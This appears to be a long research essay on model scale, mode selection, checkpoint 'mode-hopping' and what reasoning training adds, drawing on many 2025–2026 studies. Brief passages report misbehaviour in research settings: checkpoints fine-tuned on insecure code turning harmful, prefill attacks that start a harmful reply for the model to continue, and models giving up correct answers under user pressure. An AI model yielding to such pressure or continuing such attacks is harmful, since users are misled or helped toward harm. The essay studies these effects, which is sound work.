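In the last condition, 0 might stand for "negative" in one prompt and "positive" in the next. The prompt left out any task description, so models had to rely on how the examples paired texts with symbols. With random labels, even the smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by about 10 points after eight examples, and larger models did little better. With symbols, small models did poorly however many examples they saw. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 examples to match their accuracy with correct words as labels. Models improved more slowly on harder tasks,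 such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

These results count against the idea that larger models improve mainly by recognising familiar tasks better. Correct labels mattered more in larger models. This also explains why Min and colleagues saw so little effect from random labels, because most of their experiments used models of 13 billion parameters or fewer.

Larger models may recognise tasks better even though their scores with random labels stayed flat. A larger model relies more on how the examples pair texts with labels, so wrong pairs may mislead it more and cancel a gain from identifying the task. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the symbol test might also involve an advanced form of recognition, in which a model infers that 0 means "negative" and then applies a category it has already learned. They also did not test whether larger models follow a written description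 better, which is where janus had seen an effect of size.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that task recognition and task learning compete during pre-training, and that stronger competition goes with worse performance. They also found that two small models, combined adaptively, outperformed a single model with more than twice the parameters. Some of a larger model's gains can therefore come from combining existing abilities more effectively.

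### What the FrontierMath scores rule out

Most of these experiments used base models, which may continue a request instead of answering it. Post-training has largely removed that problem for clearly stated tasks. In his 2021 exchange with nostalgebraist, janus noted that OpenAI's instruction-trained models already attempted one-line commands quite reliably, while base models responded chaotically. Once a model nearly always attempts the task, recognising the task better cannot raise its score much further.

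Scores on hard problems have nevertheless kept rising. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When it came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5% on 50 problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on a corrected set of 43 problems. It then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

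The two scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the early score would have been less than 9% on the rest, so the corrections cannot explain most of the increase.

Better task recognition cannot explain the rise either. For it to explain the whole rise, the best model of 2025 would have had to misread about 19 problems in 20 and solve nearly all the others. If, more realistically, that model misread one in ten and Astra misread none, recognition would account for less than 4% of the improvement, using the same logarithmic split as before. The rest must come from something that happens after the model understands that it should solve a mathematics problem.

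That leaves room for another kind of selection, the choice of method. A model might have 20 approaches available for a problem, only one of which works, and carry out that one correctly 98% of the time. If it picks an approach at random, it solves the problem 4.9% of the time. If it learns to pick the right one every time, it reaches 98% without getting any better at carrying it out. A model that always picked the right approach but improved its execution from 5% to 98% would show almost the same rise.

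Small improvements in reliability can have a similar effect. janus gave the example of a task with 100 steps, each of which must succeed. At 90% reliability per step, the task succeeds about 0.003% of the time. At 99% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. A model might go from almost always failing at long proofs to usually succeeding while becoming only slightly more reliable at each step.

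Each of those steps can involve both deciding what to do and doing it correctly. If every such decision counts as mode selection, the mode view can explain any success, because a language model produces everything by selecting tokens. The claim can be tested only if its supporters specify the modes in advance. Researchers could then tell a model which method to use and see whether it solves problems it otherwise fails. If it does, choosing the method was probably the obstacle, and if it doesn't, the model probably lacks the skill to carry the method out. The hint would have to be brief, since finding the right idea is often most of the work in mathematics.

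The rise in scores also does not show that size was responsible. The models may have improved over those fourteen months because of more pre-training, more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning or changes to the harness. The rise does rule out the explanation that models made progress on hard problems merely by getting better at recognising which task people wanted.

### The 2021 forecast

nostalgebraist expected future language models to be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate the routine language work that GPT-3 could almost do, but would not be intelligent in any way that GPT-3 or even GPT-2 was not. Greater size would mostly make existing abilities more dependable. Models would produce text that sounded more like abstract reasoning, but he thought little would come of it. He allowed that they might become parts of an AGI one day.

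He wrote the post in July 2021 and published it unfinished that November, with a warning that he no longer fully endorsed all its claims. It therefore records an argument he had found persuasive, including some parts he had already corrected.

The forecast about reasoning was wrong for the systems developers later built. A model that solves nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4 has to get the answers right, which takes more than imitating the sound of mathematical argument. But he was right that failing one prompt is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability, and that a larger model's better score may have several causes.

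In his reply to janus, he explained why he expected so little from reasoning. He described his own thinking as a game between a "babbler", which produces candidate arguments, and a "critic", which rejects most of them. GPT-3 could not reject an argument before its words became part of the text it was continuing. He thought a language model would work better inside a larger algorithm that supplied the critic, and that transformers would for a long time gain more from memorising examples of reasoning than from learning to reason. Reasoning models now write an attempt, check it and start again within one network, so the critic did not have to be a separate program. But they learned much of this through reinforcement learning, so we cannot infer from their success whether a larger text predictor would have learned it on its own.

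## Whether scale makes the choice of behaviour reliable

Base models show how well text prediction alone teaches a network to choose between behaviours. In May 2026 Wen and colleagues published a study that tests this choice at many checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during pre-training. They found that a behaviour could vanish from one checkpoint to the next and then come back, which they call "mode-hopping".

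The researchers used two families of open models whose developers release these checkpoints: OLMo 3, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Apertus, with 8 and 70 billion. The models had received 9 to 90 times the amount of training that the Chinchilla research recommends for their size, so too little training cannot explain the results. The researchers also left out the last stages of pre-training, when developers change the mix of text, so every checkpoint they tested had learned from randomly shuffled text of the same kind.

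### Tests with a tempting wrong answer

Six of the tests use only prompts. In each, a shallow habit gives one answer and solving the problem gives another.

| Test | What the prompt contains | Shallow answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | Film reviews with "positive" and "negative" swapped, then a new favourable review | Positive | Negative |
| Repeated answers | Equations that all have the answer 83, then one that does not | 83 | 16 |
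| Rising answers | Sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3, then 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
| Truth and plausibility | Obvious truths and falsehoods, then "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury" | False | True |
| Trick questions | A bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much is the ball? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| Hidden identity | At least 90 facts about an unnamed historical figure, then a question about that person's doctor | None set | The doctor's name |

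Two further tests involve fine-tuning. In one, the researchers trained a checkpoint on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed computer function, or on the distances between an unnamed city and known ones, and asked it to identify the function or city. In the other, they trained checkpoints on insecure code, which can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The same code made some checkpoints more harmful and others slightly safer.

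The clearest example is the rising-answers test, which Wen and colleagues also call "answer+1". The full version gives the model 32 solved sums before each question. On 494 such questions, OLMo 3 32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. These checkpoints were 20 billion tokens apart, less than 1% of the text the model had seen. Its scores on ten ordinary datasets, including mathematics word problems, changed smoothly over the same training run.

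The model is unlikely to have forgotten subtraction and relearned it so quickly. In terms of the earlier formula, its skill, p(y|x,m), probably stayed about the same, while the probability that the prompt would put it into the subtracting mode, p(m|x), fell sharply. Similarly, in the hidden-identity test, OLMo 3 32B identified Adolf Hitler from the clues about 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens onward, but its accuracy on the follow-up questions swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints.

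### Other explanations for the swings

Random noise could not produce a swing this large. If each of the 494 answers varied independently, chance would typically move a score of 81% by about two points. The answers must have changed for a shared reason.

Scores on other tests also swing between checkpoints. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports dropping BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models usually oscillated between predicting the more common answer and the less common one. *Signal and Noise* (2025) gives ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles, as an example of a benchmark with high noise between checkpoints. The ten smooth datasets may therefore make ordinary scores look steadier than they are. Large swings may be common wherever a model gives two answers almost equal probability, because a slight shift then changes many answers at once.

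Counting only a model's first choice can also make a gradual change look sudden, as nostalgebraist argued from GPT-2's guesses about American presidents. Wen and colleagues therefore also measured how much more probable the correct answer was than the shallow one, and that difference swung too. To rule out trouble with following instructions, they compared the probabilities of fixed answers in every test except the hidden-identity one, so a badly formatted reply could not lower a model's score.

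The swings in the model's behaviour must build up over many training steps, rather than come from small fluctuations in the parameters at each step. The researchers trained a checkpoint of OLMo 3 32B for one more step on random documents, and its answers hardly changed, even when the step was unusually large. They also averaged the parameters of five consecutive checkpoints, which should cancel out back-and-forth movement. This reduced the swings but did not eliminate them.

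The swings also depend on the kind of problem. A checkpoint that handled flipped labels well in one set of film reviews often handled them badly in another, and the correlation between the two sets was only 0.43. Between film reviews and topic labels, it was below 0.1. But when the researchers had a language model paraphrase the reviews, performance on the original and reworded versions rose and fell together. The models seem to have many separate tendencies, each tied to a type of problem, rather than one general switch between copying and thinking, although the correlations were higher in the larger models.

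### Competition for capacity

Wen and colleagues attribute the swings to competition between circuits, which are parts of a network that carry out particular computations. Early in training, a network learns shallow circuits, such as ones that repeat an answer or continue a list. Circuits that solve the problem develop later and share a limited number of parameters with the shallow ones. The text the model has processed most recently then determines which circuits prevail.

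They tested the last part of this account with a small experiment. They already knew from the original training run which stretches of text pushed OLMo 3 32B towards continuing the list and which pushed it towards subtracting. They trained a checkpoint further on one kind of text or the other, or on a random sample. The model kept switching between the two behaviours when trained on random text, but settled into the intended one when trained on selected text.

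This supports the claim about recent text, at least for one test, but not the claim about capacity. Testing the capacity claim would require changing the network's size while keeping the text and the rest of the training the same, then tracing which circuits were active. In the May post, the researchers defined modes as "distinct algorithms implemented by distinct circuits". They dropped the phrase from the September paper and did not identify the circuits in either version.

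The choice of checkpoint can affect how well a model performs after further training. Wen and colleagues gave the same mathematics training to a checkpoint that had done well on their tests, at 4.5 trillion tokens, and one that had done badly, at 4.9 trillion. The earlier one then scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the later one 29.8%. After general post-training, the earlier one was also better at resisting attackers who write the opening words of a harmful reply for the model to continue (53% against 21%). It also did better than the final checkpoint. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, had already found that a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model did over 2% worse on several benchmarks after post-training if it had first trained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion. They attribute this to a decline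 caused by long training, not to swings, but in both studies the last checkpoint was not the best one to train further.

### What a larger model changes

Larger models did better on the tests of Wen and colleagues. On long film reviews with flipped labels, the small models never scored above 50%, while the large ones often answered correctly. On a letter-counting version of the repeated-answers test, OLMo 3 7B stayed near 0% throughout its training. It also mostly gave the tempting answer to the bat-and-ball question. The 32-billion-parameter model solved these problems more often, but not at every checkpoint.

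A model that always fails is consistent, so fewer swings between right and wrong behaviour do not always mean better selection. On easier tests, a large model may settle on the correct behaviour while a small one still swings. The large model swings on harder tests, where the small one is always wrong. The researchers therefore conclude that more parameters reduce the problem without removing it.

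Most of these comparisons give the larger model more compute, since processing a token takes about 4.6 times as much with 32 billion parameters as with 7 billion. When Wen and colleagues compared models at equal training compute, the larger ones had no advantage. The benefit may therefore come from total compute rather than size. This matters little to the case for scaling, because companies increase both size and compute, but it weakens the claim that small models fail because they have too few parameters.

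*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) reports a similar relation between size and difficulty. It measures what share of a model's error is inconsistent rather than the same mistake repeated. As models grew, the inconsistent share fell on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones.

Supporters of scaling can fairly cite the mode-hopping study. Larger models with more training chose the better behaviour more often, and Wen and colleagues write that their results do not refute the view that scale improves generalisation. If scale keeps pushing the swings between behaviours to harder problems, a large enough model might be reliable on everything people need. In the experiment with selected text, ordinary training also steadied the model without a separate controller.

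Supporters of the mode view can point out that the loss and the ordinary benchmarks gave no sign of the collapse at the 2.19-trillion-token checkpoint. This is strong evidence that a falling loss does not prove that a model selects behaviours well, but it is much weaker evidence for the controller claim. An AGI would keep meeting problems at the edge of its ability, where the swings occur, but nobody has shown that better training cannot remove the swings there too.

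The study is limited evidence for either side. Its tests are deliberately small and artificial, and the largest model has 70 billion parameters. The four random seeds varied the examples in the prompts but not the training run, so it is unknown whether a second training run of OLMo 3 would collapse at the same point. No other group appears to have published a replication or a critique.

The swings in the study are differences between checkpoints, not a single model switching behaviour on demand. A person who uses a finished model deals with only one checkpoint, which has whichever tendency it had when training stopped. For some problems, that tendency may be partly a matter of luck. Post-training can then change it, and the researchers did not run their six prompt tests on post-trained models.

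### The phases of a whole training run

An earlier study, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025), found a much more orderly process. It examined 1,418 checkpoints of models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. The models used three network designs, including the transformer, and two collections of training text. For over 110,000 words in ordinary sentences, the study compared the probability each model gave the word with three simple measures: how common the word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to the rest of the sentence.

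All the models went through the same three phases. At first, their predictions mostly followed how common each word was. That influence then weakened while the influence of five-word sequences grew, and finally both levelled off. At the peak of the first phase, the three clues together accounted for 86–98% of the variation in the models' predictions, and after the earliest steps they always accounted for at least half. Larger models moved further from word frequency. The researchers suggest this may be because small models have too little capacity to learn more complex relations. The phases usually came earlier in larger models of one family, but later in the larger model of another.

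The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Michaelov and colleagues averaged over ordinary sentences, where continuing a familiar pattern is usually right, so copying and thinking mostly give the same answer. The mode-hopping tests use only prompts where copying and thinking give different answers. Such prompts are rare in normal text, so even a complete reversal on them would hardly affect the average. The swings also appeared after training on trillions of tokens, whereas two of the three network designs in the earlier study had trained on only about 2 billion.

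Research on models' internals also suggests that an orderly average can hide uneven learning. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge et al., 2026) describes a first stage in which a model learns the statistics of text and a second in which it develops more specific internal features. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining* reports that a model can move from memorising to generalising at different times for different groups of training data. This unevenness fits the low correlations between the mode-hopping tests, although neither study found models going back and forth.

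### The same question in different words

To be reliable in practice, a finished model should behave the same way when someone rewords a request. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 post-trained models on factual questions and mathematics problems. They used GPT-4.1-mini to paraphrase each question and two automatic checks to discard paraphrases that changed the meaning. They also turned off the randomness in the models' replies, so a different answer had to come from the wording.

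Average accuracy rarely changed by more than five points, but results on individual questions changed in both directions. Qwen 3 with 1.7 billion parameters scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, both with the original wording and when the researchers took the most frequent result for each question across all wordings. The two sets of results differed on 23% of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out.

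The six Qwen 3 models show the effect of size. In the table, a question has conflicting results if at least two wordings of it led to different outcomes. On GSM8K, the outcome depends on the answer. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, a reply is graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

| Parameters | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K conflicts | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
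| 0.6 billion | 62.7% | 47.6% | 0.0% | 8.2% |
| 1.7 billion | 83.1% | 31.7% | 1.1% | 47.2% |
| 4 billion | 90.8% | 23.1% | 1.7% | 43.1% |
| 8 billion | 93.2% | 20.8% | 3.0% | 35.6% |
| 14 billion | 94.6% | 17.2% | 5.0% | 38.5% |
| 32 billion | 94.2% | 16.5% | 4.2% | 35.5% |

On GSM8K, larger models were clearly more consistent across paraphrases. This partly reflects greater skill, since a model that gets nearly everything right has few wrong answers to conflict with its right ones. The largest model still gave conflicting results on almost three times as many questions as it got wrong in their original form. Some of those conflicts may come from faulty paraphrases, since a single one is enough to create a conflict. Human annotators agreed with the automatic checks on 92–98% of a sample. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks did not change their conclusions.

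On SimpleQA, conflicts stopped falling at around 8 billion parameters. The models were rarely right, so most conflicts were probably between a wrong answer and no attempt. The wording seems to have affected whether the model guessed or declined to answer, which is a choice of behaviour rather than a difference in knowledge.

Some newer models also respond differently when a prompt is reworded. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) measured how often five models that handle both images and text gave up a correct answer when the user pressured them. For one kind of pressure, the rate ranged from 47% to 68% across four wordings. *AlienBench* (2026), which scores models for originality on a ten-point scale, compared six wordings of its prompt. Between a typical pair of wordings, a model's average score differed by 1.2 points, and the ranking of the models changed noticeably.

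*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used 262 reworded prompts to test how four models make decisions and found no reliable change in the rate of the behaviour it measured. But this rate is also an average, so opposite changes on individual prompts could have cancelled out, as they did in the Qwen tests.

The same problem affects a standard measure for agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide an agent's accuracy on reworded instructions by its accuracy on the originals. If rewording makes the agent fail ten tasks it had completed and complete ten it had failed, it still gets a perfect score. They measure consistency between repeated runs separately, as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent completes the task. An agent that always succeeds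 or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Across 15 models released over two years, overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose much more. The overall reliability score also includes other measures, such as how well an agent predicts its own failures, so it does not isolate the choice of behaviour.

Faghih and colleagues also tried to make models less dependent on wording by having them paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering. Six of seven models gave more correct answers, which the researchers interpret as recovering knowledge the models already had. For GPT-4.1, correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8% with almost no increase in wrong ones. For Qwen 3 with 8 billion parameters, correct answers rose from 2.7% to 4.0%, but wrong answers rose from 48% to 76% because the model declined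 to answer far less often.

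## Whether reasoning training teaches new skills or when to use old ones

Developers of open models often release both a base model and a reasoning model trained from it, so researchers can study what the extra training added. If it mainly taught the model when to use behaviours it already had, then an external system that controls when the base model uses them could give it most of the reasoning model's ability without changing its parameters. Venhoff and colleagues built such a system to test this.

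### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

Their method has four steps:

1. They had reasoning models answer about 12,000 exam questions, which produced about 430,000 sentences of reasoning. They averaged a model's activations over each sentence and trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that here sorts sentences into groups. They settled on 5 to 15 groups per model. A language model then named each group after the behaviour its sentences shared, such as "Problem Decomposition".
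2. They fed the reasoning model's answers to the base model and noted where it would have written a different next token. For each behaviour, they trained a steering vector that made the base model more likely to agree at those points. A small extra network set the strength of each push.
3. They then ran both models side by side on new problems. Where the two preferred the same next token, the combined system wrote it. Where they differed, the autoencoder read the reasoning model's activations and picked the most active behaviour, and the base model continued with that behaviour's vector added.
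4. They measured how much of the gap between the two models had closed:

recovery = (combined score − base score) / (reasoning score − base score)

One test problem is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The base model got it wrong. The combined system first got 1, then wrote that this seemed too low and tried particular values. With a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, it reached the correct answer, 17. The researchers had steered about 12% of its tokens.

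The October 2025 version of the study reported recovery of up to 91%. That figure came from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. In the ICML 2026 version, the same model recovers only 14% on the same test. An earlier conference abstract described five models as trained by reinforcement learning, evidently including QwQ. The final version describes four that way and lists QwQ separately, because its developers trained it by imitation before using reinforcement learning.

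The final version covers nine pairs of models and three sets of mathematics problems. The combined systems recovered about 76% of the gap for the four models trained only by reinforcement learning, and 11% for the distilled ones. (The 11% fits the published scores only if QwQ is included. The four distilled models alone average about 8.5%.)

### Why distillation gives a different result

A distilled model's teacher may reason in ways the student's base model never could. Steering can only bring out what the base model already contains, so Venhoff and colleagues conclude that distillation changes the behaviours themselves. As further evidence, the steering vectors for the reinforcement-learning models became much better during training at predicting the reasoning model's next token than those for the distilled models.

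The researchers also argue that the two kinds of reasoning model perform about equally well at the same size, so the difference in recovery must come from the vectors. That isn't true of their smallest matched pair. The distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 93% on MATH500, while the one trained by reinforcement learning scored 59%, and the two had different base models. The comparison is fairer at 32 billion parameters, where three reasoning models share one base:

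| Reasoning model | Training | Test | Base | Combined | Reasoning | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Reinforcement learning | GSM8K | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Reinforcement learning | MATH500 | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill | Distillation | GSM8K | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| R1-Distill | Distillation | MATH500 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
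| QwQ | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | GSM8K | 69.7% | 77.9% | 97.9% | 29% |
| QwQ | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | MATH500 | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

The base model and the final scores are nearly the same in all three cases, but recovery is far higher for Open-Reasoner-Zero. On this evidence, reasoning training teaches more than when to use existing skills, both in distilled models and in at least one model whose developers combined both methods. The researchers acknowledge that low recovery might also mean their method for finding vectors missed behaviours the base model did have.

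Among the distilled models, recovery was near zero for the two smallest and about 15–20% for the two largest. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that larger base models can already do more of what a teacher model demonstrates. If so, training may have to teach a small model a new behaviour but teach a large one only when to use it.

For the reinforcement-learning models, the trend on MATH500 was roughly the opposite. Recovery was 95% and 83% for the two smallest models and 50% and 60% for the two largest. Timing explained less of the improvement in the larger models, at least as measured by this method.

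Differences in the prompts may also explain part of every gap. The base model was asked only to answer the question, while the reasoning models were told to reason step by step. A better prompt might have raised the base model's score without any steering. That gain would still come from better selection, but it would depend less on reasoning training.

### How much the timing signal contributes

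The classifier that determines when to steer depends on a complete reasoning model, which runs alongside the base model at every token.

Venhoff and colleagues tested the parts of their system on two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, and found that the choice of behaviour, the vector and the timing all contribute. The full system recovered about 77% of the gap for both pairs. Applying a randomly chosen behaviour at the right moments reduced recovery to 20–28%. Keeping the right behaviour and moment but replacing the vectors with random directions made both systems worse than the base model alone. Steering at random moments made the smaller system slightly worse than its base model, though the larger one still recovered 28%.

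A rough calculation suggests that the interventions could carry enough information to reveal the answers, although the researchers argue that there are too few of them. Choosing among 15 behaviours carries up to about four bits of information, where a bit is one yes-or-no choice. If the system steers 60 tokens of a 500-token answer, the choices could carry more than 200 bits, while specifying a whole number below 1,000 takes only ten. Nothing suggests that the vectors encode answers, since the researchers trained them to bring out general behaviours. But the reasoning model may still help with more than timing. If the base model is about to write 54 where the reasoning model would write 56, the system can use the disagreement as a sign that something may be wrong.

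A stricter test would train the classifier to choose the moments using only the base model's activations. If recovery stayed high, the only thing missing from the base model would be a rule for when to act.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how few token choices a base model needs to take from its reasoning-trained version to perform nearly as well. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning on mathematics, which raised its score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These replacements affected about 4% of tokens and raised the base model's score to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training.

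The trained model usually opened with "Alright, I have this problem", while the base model often started calculating at once. When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to begin with "Alright" and let it write the rest, its score rose to 13.2%, which was 35% of the gain. Like "Let's think step by step", the word must have changed how the model approached the problem. This is probably the clearest example of mode selection in the study.

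The later tokens contributed more, another 5.2 percentage points, but their role is harder to identify. The mixed answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% of them is about 250 decisions per answer. Some of these may have prompted the base model to check its work, while others may have supplied the right next step in the algebra. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not produce the same benefit, and neither did knowing only where the models disagreed. When Zhang and colleagues kept the same opening but used the base model's own first choice at those points, the score reached only 14.7%.

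They also tried to get the gain from the base model alone, using power sampling, which favours whole answers that already have a high probability under that model. This raised the MATH500 score from 71.1% to 73.5%, well below the trained model's 84.4%, and gave no consistent gain on AIME. Reinforcement learning therefore did more than make the base model's most likely answers even more likely, though other sampling methods might do better.

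### A signal that only the reasoning model uses

Reasoning models often write "Wait" and abandon an approach partway through, a behaviour researchers call backtracking. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for its origin in Meta's base model Llama-3.1-8B and in a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distilling R1 into the same network.

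They collected 300 reasoning traces and had GPT-4o mark where backtracking occurred. They then ran the text through the base model and recorded its activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each of those points. From these they subtracted the average activations over all the text, which left a direction associated with the moments before backtracking.

Adding this direction made the reasoning model, but not the base model, backtrack more often. A direction computed from the reasoning model's own activations gave the same result, and the two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (identical directions have a similarity of 1). The direction had little direct connection to the word "Wait" in the models' output layers, so it did not simply make that word more likely.

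This does not fit neatly with the idea that base models already have the skills to reason and only need to learn when to use them. The base model already contained a signal that tends to come before backtracking, but it did not backtrack in response. Training seems to have connected this existing signal to a new response. If the signal means something like "this may be wrong", the base model had part of what it needed to determine when to backtrack, but lacked part of the ability to do it.

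In a shorter account of the work, Ward, Lin and colleagues report that they tested whether the signal represents uncertainty and got inconclusive results. The signal was also active in much of the text that didn't lead to backtracking, so it can be only one part of the mechanism. They studied a single distilled model and call their result an existence proof. Venhoff's team found that distillation changes behaviours more than reinforcement learning does, so a model trained only by reinforcement learning might give a different result.

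### Giving the base model many attempts

Researchers can also look for hidden skills by letting a base model try a problem many times. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. By the earlier formula, a model with a 5% chance on each attempt has a pass@64 of 1 − 0.95^64, or about 96%. Someone who saw only one attempt would probably miss that the model can solve the problem.

Training can improve a model's first attempt while reducing the number of problems it can ever solve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems in one attempt. Training raises this chance to 50% on 60 of them and lowers it to zero on the other 40. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 5% to 30%. With 64 attempts at each problem, the trained model almost always solves those 60, while the base model solves about 96.

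Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. They gave the same prompts to models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at k = 128.

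Yue's team also checked whether the trained models reasoned in ways new to the base model. With enough attempts, the base model could solve almost every 2024 AIME problem that the trained model solved. The base model also assigned a fairly high probability to the trained model's written reasoning, so it could plausibly have produced that reasoning itself. The researchers conclude that current reinforcement learning helps models find good reasoning more efficiently but does not create new kinds of reasoning.

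Distillation again gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 stayed well above its base model at every k tested. Steering and repeated sampling are quite different methods, but neither could reproduce the effect of distillation from the base model. Both therefore indicate that distillation adds something reinforcement learning did not.

### Whether success after many attempts is luck

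A base model might reach the right answer through bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the answer to a given problem about 6% of the time with 64 attempts and about 64% of the time with 1,024. A language model's guesses are not random, but the risk of lucky answers also grows with the number of attempts.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the mode-hopping study, proposed a stricter measure. It counts an attempt only if another language model judges both the answer and the reasoning correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning scored higher than its base model at every number of attempts (k) up to 1,024.

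They also explain how rewarding only the final answer can improve the reasoning. In the usual training method, a model writes a group of responses to one question. Each response's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose 20% of the responses contain sound reasoning, which leads to the right answer 90% of the time, while unsound reasoning does so 10% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.26. Responses with sound reasoning then score +1.46 on average and the others −0.36, so training makes sound reasoning more common.

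This argument works only if some of the answers already contain sound reasoning. It explains why correct reasoning becomes more frequent, which we would also expect if training mainly improved selection.

Yue's team had already checked for lucky answers by reading some of the reasoning. On GSM8K, they looked at the 25 problems that the base model solved at least once but less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, at least one attempt had valid reasoning. On AIME, they could judge six such problems, and five had a valid attempt. Luck therefore explains little of the GSM8K result, but six problems are too few to tell whether the same is true of AIME, the harder test.

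Programming is a better check, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance. Yue's team found the same pattern in programming as in mathematics. But Wen, Liu and colleagues cite later work by another group in which a trained model stayed ahead of the base model on a programming benchmark, no matter how many attempts the base model had.

### Longer training

Some researchers reply that Yue's team stopped training too early. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), they think reinforcement learning can find new solutions if the tasks are unfamiliar enough and training continues for long enough. In the runs by Yue's team, longer training raised the success rate on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% on the first attempt, but steadily lowered it when the model had 256 attempts. The team left open whether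 much more training would eventually let a model outperform its base model when both have many attempts.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a training run that continued for 2,000 steps after progress appeared to have stopped. Much of the early improvement had come from learning the required answer format. But accuracy under a grader that ignored formatting rose from 30.0% to 40.8% during the extra steps, so the model had also become better at reaching the right answer.

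That improvement need not come from a new skill. The same study took 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved 23.5% of them on one attempt, 91% within 16 attempts and all within 64. These are school word problems, though, and training may add more on problems that the base model almost never solves. The survey similarly suggests that reinforcement learning improves selection where the base model already succeeds but may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability.

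Zhang and colleagues found that a model can become more accurate without losing its variety. When their base model used the fully trained model's tokens only where the two disagreed, it solved 67.5% of the AIME problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the fully trained model. Each attempt takes more compute because both models run at every token, so this is a finding about training and not a practical way to save compute.

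### Combining old skills

A model that can do two things separately may still be unable to do one after the other. If reinforcement learning teaches it to combine them, it has arguably gained a new skill, even though both parts are old. Lifan Yuan and colleagues argue for this in "From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))". In f(g(x)), the output of g becomes the input of f.

*Select and Improve* (2026) found a condition on this result. Its problems were chains of calculations in which each step needed the previous answer. A model that had seen worked examples with two calculations improved substantially after reinforcement learning on problems with three to five. A model that knew each kind of calculation but had seen no combined examples did not improve at all. The study acknowledges that this is in tension with the finding by Yuan's team that knowing the separate skills was enough.

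Training on the parts alone seems to be even less effective. In *OMEGA* (2025), a test of mathematical generalisation, models often scored above 69% on separate skills after reinforcement learning but usually failed when a problem needed two of them together. On problems that required a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but that practising the skills separately might not prepare a model to combine them.

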